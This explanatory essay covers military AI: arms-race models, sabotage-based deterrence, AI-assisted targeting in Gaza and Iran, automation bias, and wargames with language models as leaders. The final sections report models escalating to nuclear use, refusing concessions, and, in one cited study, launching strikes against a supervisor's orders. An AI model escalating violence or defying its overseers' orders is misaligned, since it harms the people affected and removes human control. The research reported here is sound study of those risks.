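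Automated nuclear launch looks more like a stag hunt. A state gains little by handing the decision to software, and it risks destroying itself by mistake. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will keep control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would do so, because the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called "dead hand", and a weak state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack might want something similar. Such a state may think it is better off automating even if others hold back 4.

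Software that runs whole battles is harder to classify. It might give a large advantage in its first war, but once both sides had it, they would face Work's problem. Governments act on the advantage they expect, and as with poison gas, they may expect 4 and get 2.5.

### What happens to safety in a race?

The two-state game leaves out accidents. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model them in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

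A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*). It rises with *μ*, because teams gain less by cutting safety when skill counts for more.

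Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

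Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes safety risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes them to stay ahead. Adding teams can reduce the danger in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take these risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

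These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single prize, one round, and teams that know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds. Those assumptions fit a race to build a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, reasonably well if the first one settles the contest. They fit drones and targeting software badly, since armies introduce those year by year and can fix them after a failure. The result about information concerns how capable each team is, so it gives no reason to hide whether a state is keeping an agreement.

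Experts also disagree about secrecy and speed in the real contest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long one in which nobody knows how close a rival is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work. She argues that a faster, more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI gets more capable. A faster race may also not be more open, because a government that thinks it is in a race has good reason to keep its progress secret. Rivals would then still not know how close each other is to AGI.

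Military history offers some evidence that hurry leads to accidents. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 marines. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the pressure didn't come from a race with an enemy. The case also shows that restraint need not be a sacrifice, because an army that delays a weapon for failing its tests gives up little that it could have relied on.

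### Is there an arms race?

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons would start a "global AI arms race". Scharre argued in 2021 that no such race existed. He used a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more states at once, driven by their rivalry. Spending normally grows by 4–5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in an arms race. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget. He also objected that AI is not a weapon, and compared it to electricity.

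The American figures look very different now. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the office that leads its work on drones and autonomy, up from $225.9 million a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). MeriTalk reports a request of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives a total request of $1,450 billion. The AI arsenal would be about 3% of that, and the drone and AI requests together nearly 8%. Much of the money would buy airframes and radios, so the share comparable to Scharre's 0.7% is probably between those two figures. The total request is 42% larger than the 2026 budget, far above Wallace's threshold.

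The request may not become spending, however. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of the drone money depended on reconciliation, a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Wallace's test also requires a second state. China's official defence budget, which leaves out some military spending, grew by 7.2% in 2025, faster than Wallace's norm but below his threshold. China publishes no figure for military AI. On this evidence, the United States is planning to spend like a country in an arms race, but it is unclear whether China is doing the same.

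CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, and that carefully chosen statistics can show almost any country ahead. The point about companies is less reassuring now that eight of them supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

The term "arms race" is most doubtful when applied to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studied the idea of such a race and concluded that people linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of it. Some of those people work for technology companies that would benefit. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China could start racing if it came to believe the story. Scharre prefers the biological sense of the term, in which predator and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains. That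 seems the best use of it, because it describes what happens without depending on how much states spend.

### Could one state win outright?

The case for racing would be much stronger if the winner could keep its lead permanently. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think this is possible. If AI systems took over AI research completely, each generation of systems would build a better one, and a lead of months could become overwhelming. The leading state could then invent "superweapons", such as a missile defence that made its rivals' nuclear weapons useless.

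Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a loop would keep accelerating, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI still needs chips, factories and electricity. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work coding agents do for AI developers. That would support the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that one country would be alone in the lead.

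James Fearon, who contributed to the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive even a large lead in AI. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy nearly every missile and submarine on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its control systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. This argument is convincing for any technology people can describe today, but less so for a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to predict a superintelligence's weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

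Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. The belief that a rival has a decisive advantage may therefore be more dangerous than the advantage itself. A government that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may attack first, even if Fearon is right and the rival could never have done it.

Some advocates of racing want the lead for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe before anyone else had it. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes China wouldn't strike while it fell behind and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. The second assumption looks doubtful, since Hegseth's strategy puts speed before caution.

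### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Governments would watch each other's biggest AI projects. If a project seemed close to handing its research over to AI entirely, rivals would begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. In the two-state game, the threat is supposed to reduce what a state gains by racing alone until the state does better by holding back.

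Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to hold back. A state that stops its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try. Suppose that restraint is worth 3 to a state, that racing without being sabotaged is worth 4, and that sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten. If successful sabotage also leaves the state at 3, the expected value of racing is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1, slightly more than restraint. If sabotage leaves it at 2.5, the expected value falls to 2.65 and the threat works. Sabotage therefore deters a state only if it would lose more than the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racer would also have to pay to protect its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal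 its intentions to the world.

Other critics doubt that states could carry out the plan. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) compares it unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, where retaliation is reliable and the victim knows who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this objection doesn't apply, because MAIM stops a project in advance and works just as well if nobody knows who did it. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the final leap to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Neither side can settle this, because nobody has observed such a leap.

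*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the plan also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but open enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising, but warn that if defences improve enough to stop covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles will remain and the threat will become dangerously unstable. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to need this threat, both have nuclear weapons.

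Two proposals from RAND, an American research institute, rely on resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. In the two-state game, resilience improves the result for a state that holds back while its rival does not, so a state needs less trust in its rival to hold back. Resilience also helps if the rival never intended to restrain itself, so it is less risky than MAIM.

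Resilience and the threat of sabotage conflict, though. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage works only while the projects stay vulnerable. If a government followed RAND's advice to harden its data centres, Beijing or Washington could see it as preparing to race.

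## Does AI in targeting harm more civilians or fewer?

Supporters of AI in targeting say it will spare civilians because software can identify targets more accurately than frightened, tired people can. Critics expect more civilian deaths because armies will strike more often, on bad data and with less checking. No public evidence settles this. Recent wars suggest that AI lets armies hit far more targets, and that the danger to civilians from each strike depends heavily on the data and on how seriously people check it.

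### The humanitarian case

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of the humanitarian case. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he starts with how badly people behave in war, citing a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating them. He argues that a robot can hold its fire until it is sure, because it doesn't need to protect itself, and that it doesn't panic or want revenge. It might also combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier could, and record crimes by its own side.

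Arkin adds that people under stress tend to see what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought it was a fighter descending to attack, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing. They might have held fire if they had trusted the system more.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot that broke coded rules drawn from the law of war. He doesn't claim that robots with such a governor exist. He has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they can do better than human soldiers, though he doesn't require them to be perfect.

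The United States made a broader case to the CCW in a 2018 paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The paper argued that munitions could disarm themselves so they don't injure people years later. Software could show commanders where civilians are and predict a weapon's effects more accurately, and automated targeting could make strikes more precise. Machines that protect troops could also give them time to think before they shoot back. Of these uses, only automated targeting might let a machine choose the target, so a government could accept most of the paper and still oppose autonomous weapons.

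Some lawyers and soldiers make similar points about AI that advises people. Megan Ezekannagha, quoted in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026), argues that AI can help the Army hit enemy artillery faster and "strengthen compliance by improving target validation". Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he ordered fire on it. It was the wrong place, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine decide in close combat, where it might have to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

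Arkin is right that the fair comparison is with real soldiers, who make terrible mistakes. But his argument fits a robot in a firefight much better than the AI that armies now use most for targeting. Systems like Maven help people choose targets from headquarters that are often far from the fighting. Fear and rage matter less there than outdated data and haste, which software can make worse.

### How AI could make things worse

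In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that armies use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces hit a target about every 86 seconds. Officers had prepared many of the targets in advance and many people worked at once, so this figure doesn't measure how long they spent on each one. But if strikes increase tenfold and the number of people checking them doesn't, officers must shorten the checks or skip some.

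The software's mistakes are a separate danger. In the Pentagon's tests of an older version of Maven, its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. But a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of the risk to civilians. Missing a tank and labeling a bus as a tank both count as errors, but only the second puts the bus's passengers in danger.

Bad data can do harm even if the software works perfectly. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify failures it didn't cause, by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make their judgements. A wrong address that might have misled one colleague in a paper file can end up on a strike list within minutes if it is in a system that feeds every headquarters, and it will look as reliable as every other entry.

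### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting systems comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at *+972 Magazine*. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 he described Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

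According to those officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved its wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man came home, and the air force often bombed him there, with his family. The officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and in some cases over 100 for a senior commander.

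The army rejected much of this. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The army is more open about the Gospel. In November 2023 it said the system helped it produce targets quickly, and that it aimed for precise attacks with little harm to civilians. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

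The two accounts of Lavender, one of a database that scores people and the other of a system that identifies militants, could be descriptions of the same software by people with different interests. They disagree mainly about what analysts did with the scores, and only the army's records could settle that.

People, not software, set the number of civilians that the army was willing to kill. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the paper that its rules had changed, but said that it had followed the law. A loose rule can kill far more people when an army has tens of thousands of targets than when it has 50, even if most of the targets are correctly identified. On the officers' account, Lavender's largest effect probably came from the length of its target list, more than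 from its errors.

No one knows how many people died because of either system. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, but it doesn't distinguish between civilians and fighters, or between deaths in strikes that AI proposed and other deaths.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Amnesty International counted 156, and Iranian officials at first said at least 175.

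The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported in September that the experts had ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If the experts are right about the aim, the missiles worked as intended, and the mistake was in what American planners believed about the building.

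The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, reported the preliminary findings of the US military's inquiry in March. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the strike's coordinates. The investigators didn't yet know why nobody had caught the error.

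The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry.

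Accounts from March suggest that AI had little or no part in this. Barnes and colleagues reported that investigators had looked into AI models and other software, and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, said that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had built up over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

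A different account appeared in September, when Bloomberg reported on the internal review. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarised the review's findings as old intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and too much trust in AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven took in the outdated label and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack that day. Some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg didn't report that the software had ordered the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision.

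Both accounts attribute the original mistake to people, but they differ over whether Maven then carried it forward. Both rest on anonymous sources. People who favour military AI have a reason to blame the analysts, and analysts have a reason to blame the software. The later account probably deserves more weight because it draws on people involved in a longer review, but the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it. In March, Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to answer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By late October the Pentagon hadn't published its findings and had conceded only, in a May statement by Admiral Cooper, that its inquiry linked the strike to an American missile.

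The available evidence suggests that Maven passed on an error and that some people trusted it too much. It doesn't show that the school would have survived without Maven. Similar mistakes have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked.

The case also partly supports the other side, because software might have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, would have revealed the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says such platforms can warn users when data is old and prompt them to get newer images, so someone either didn't set up the warning or ignored it. Central Command has since expanded its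 use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

The Pentagon had also removed some of the people whose job was to catch such errors. In 2022 it started a programme to map where civilians were and study the risks before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that no such specialist assessed the school before the strike. Lawfare therefore blames a deeply flawed targeting process, whether or not AI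 was part of it. This seems the best explanation of the Minab strike, though a flawed process does more damage when software speeds it up.

### The Patriot accidents

Armies had trouble checking machines long before language models. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and in April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two accidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the radar.

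The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile flying at the battery, and the aircraft's electronic identification signal wasn't working. The crew had very little time to decide. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made some sense against a barrage of missiles, but Iraq fired few, and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

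The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so there were perhaps millions of occasions on which a battery could see a friendly aircraft. Even a very small chance of error on each one made an accident likely. Software that proposes thousands of targets has the same problem, because even if its error rate is very low in tests, its mistakes can still kill people regularly in use.

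The 2003 Patriot accidents show that an army can keep a person in charge of the firing decision and still train that person to accept the machine's output. They can't show how Maven performs, because the victims were aircrew and the Patriot's software was much simpler than today's AI.

### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how often this happens. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task. All the students monitored gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges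 contradicted it.

Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification study is closer to military work. It found the most over-reliance among people who knew a little about AI. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some read that the adviser was highly competent, and others read that it was less competent. Both this description and the difficulty of the task affected how readily people switched. Officers may therefore check software less if their army presents it as proven, however good the software is.

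None of the participants in either study was about to kill anyone, and real officers might take more care. But expertise alone may not protect them. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Instructions and training didn't prevent it. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students who knew they would have to answer for their accuracy made fewer such errors. But accountability helps only if people have time to check. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

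### Why is the question so hard to answer?

The obvious test would compare strikes planned with AI to similar strikes planned without it. The Iran war provides almost no strikes without AI for this comparison. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. Strikes from older wars are a poor substitute because the enemy, terrain, weapons and rules were different. Researchers also can't easily separate the effect of AI from the effect of changes in the rules, because both came at about the same time. The Pentagon ended its civilian-harm programme months before the Iran war, and Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths just as it began to use Lavender widely.

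Governments also keep the necessary data secret. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, says the United States first acknowledged AI's role in specific strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. For a useful study, researchers would need to know which targets the software proposed, how many of them people rejected, and who died. Even the official death counts are incomplete. The Pentagon says its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that figure excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The UN mission counted more deaths than that from the Minab strike alone.

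Disasters on that scale are rare, which makes averages unreliable. The 157 deaths at Minab come to about 0.012 per strike when spread over 13,500 strikes. Luck alone could explain why one campaign had no such disaster and another had two, even if their methods were equally careful.

Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on what people choose to count. The numbers in this example are invented:

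| | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| **AI, same number of strikes** | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
| **AI, four times as many strikes** | 4,000 | 0.2 | 800 |
| **AI, four times the pace, war half as long** | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 |

In every row with AI, each strike kills 60% fewer civilians. If the army makes the same number of strikes, 300 fewer civilians die. If it makes four times as many, 300 more die. Deaths stay the same if it makes two and a half times as many. An army's claim that AI has made its strikes much safer and its critics' claim that more civilians are dying could therefore both be true.

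The last row is the best reply for supporters of AI, since a faster campaign might end a war sooner. Iran is a discouraging example, because O'Connor reported that it was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes. And if Maven did allow ten times as many strikes, and the pace lasted, each strike would have to kill 90% fewer civilians on average to keep the total from rising.

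The extra strikes may also bring less military gain. An army with few targets normally attacks the most important ones first. If software then adds thousands more, many will be minor, like the junior militants that Abraham's sources described. The law of war permits less civilian harm when the military gain is smaller, so an army ought to become stricter as it moves down the list, but according to those officers, Israel became less strict.

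## Could AI make a crisis more likely to become a war?

A crisis can become a war because leaders decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking, or because their forces start fighting before the leaders have made a decision. AI could contribute to both, though most of the ways it might do so also have a version that makes war less likely. No war is known to have started because of AI, so the evidence comes almost entirely from war games.

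### Six ways AI could escalate a crisis

The most familiar worry is that machines react faster than leaders can confer. If a patrol drone fires on a boat at night, and both navies have software that returns fire within seconds, several ships could be burning before either president is awake. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down so that tempers can cool. But faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If software needs two minutes instead of ten to identify a radar contact, they gain eight minutes.

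Opposing systems may also interact in ways that nobody has tested, because an army can't test its software against an enemy's secret software. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology book about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon. One program always set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other always charged about 27% more than the first. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they kept raising the price. Two patrol programs could escalate in the same way if each responds a little more strongly than the other side's last move. Such interactions have no obvious benefit, though states could agree on rules to contain the danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their ships' crews in 1972.

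Software may also misread signals meant for people. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through the American blockade to give Moscow more time. A person can understand the purpose of that decision, but ship-tracking software might record only a gap in the blockade. But a system with records of thousands of military exercises might recognise a manoeuvre as routine when frightened officers don't.

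Uncrewed weapons let a country use force without risking the lives of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and an Iranian general said that his forces had spared a crewed aircraft flying nearby. The lack of a crew seems to have made Iran more willing to shoot the drone down, but it also made the American response milder. President Trump called off a strike on Iran, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make small clashes more common but each one less likely to grow, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

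Better surveillance could threaten nuclear forces. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks that are hard to find, and AI that searches satellite images could help an enemy find them. Suppose a country has 50 such launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying them all is about 61%. Fearon's argument that a disarming attack is hopeless seems sound at 90% but doubtful at 99%. The country can't be sure which case applies, and might plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. Satellite images can also calm a crisis if they show that the other side's missiles haven't moved.

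Finally, automation bias may lead overloaded officials to act on a flawed recommendation, as Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. If a system wrongly concludes that a neighbour's exercise is cover for an invasion, the government might call up its reserves. The neighbour might then move troops to the border in response, making the original warning look correct. A better system would list the innocent explanations and show how often similar warnings had been wrong, which a human adviser with a career to protect may be reluctant to do.

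### A wargame with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Players could decide how much autonomy to give their forces, and some gave their machines more to show that they wouldn't back down. This signal is risky because the players give up some control over their forces. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

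Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people in danger has more reason to fight if someone attacks them. But this was a single game about machines that didn't exist yet, with rules its designers had to invent. The game shows that accidental escalation is plausible but provides little evidence of how likely it is.

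### Language models as national leaders

Later experiments replaced the human players with large language models. In one by Rivera and colleagues, eight copies of the same model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran ten games for each of three starting situations. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear tendency to calm down later.

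In games that started peacefully, nuclear attacks made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched them about 7% of the time, once with the written reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Ranking the models by score alone can make one that uses nuclear weapons look safer than one that takes no violent action. An act of posturing earned 4 points and a nuclear attack 60, so fifteen acts of posturing counted as much as one nuclear attack. In the games that started peacefully, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points with no violent actions. Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons but scored only 4.4, largely because it took about a third as many actions.

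In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more elaborate simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. Each then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice, and the action didn't have to match the announcement.

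Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, and the mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to their starting positions. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. A safety test without a deadline might therefore have missed the model's most dangerous behaviour. Payne accepts that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

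The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it is the share of games that crossed the threshold at least once, and each game offered many chances to do so. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two leaders made about 32 choices. If each choice had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, 97% of games would cross it at least once. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model crossed the threshold in at most 11% of its choices. Also, two of the actions above Payne's threshold are threats rather than strikes.

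The rules favoured escalation as well. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon, so a small nuclear strike made later threats count for more. In one scenario, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

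Payne also included random accidents, which could make a nuclear action up to three steps more severe but never milder. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents that happened to GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini launched the third on purpose. A leader that made concessions under these rules would mostly have lost territory, so the models may have refused to concede because the rules discouraged it. Their refusal is weak evidence that they would do the same in a real crisis, where a leader can gain a lot from a compromise.

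Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to Payne's rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. In simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

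### What do these games say about AI advisers?

Games in which language models play heads of state show how the models act with full authority and how they react to each other. No government is known to plan on giving a model that authority. The games can't show how people would use a model as an adviser. A person can reject its advice, ask for alternatives or draw on information the model lacks, but can also make things worse by asking leading questions or picking the one reckless idea on a list of five.

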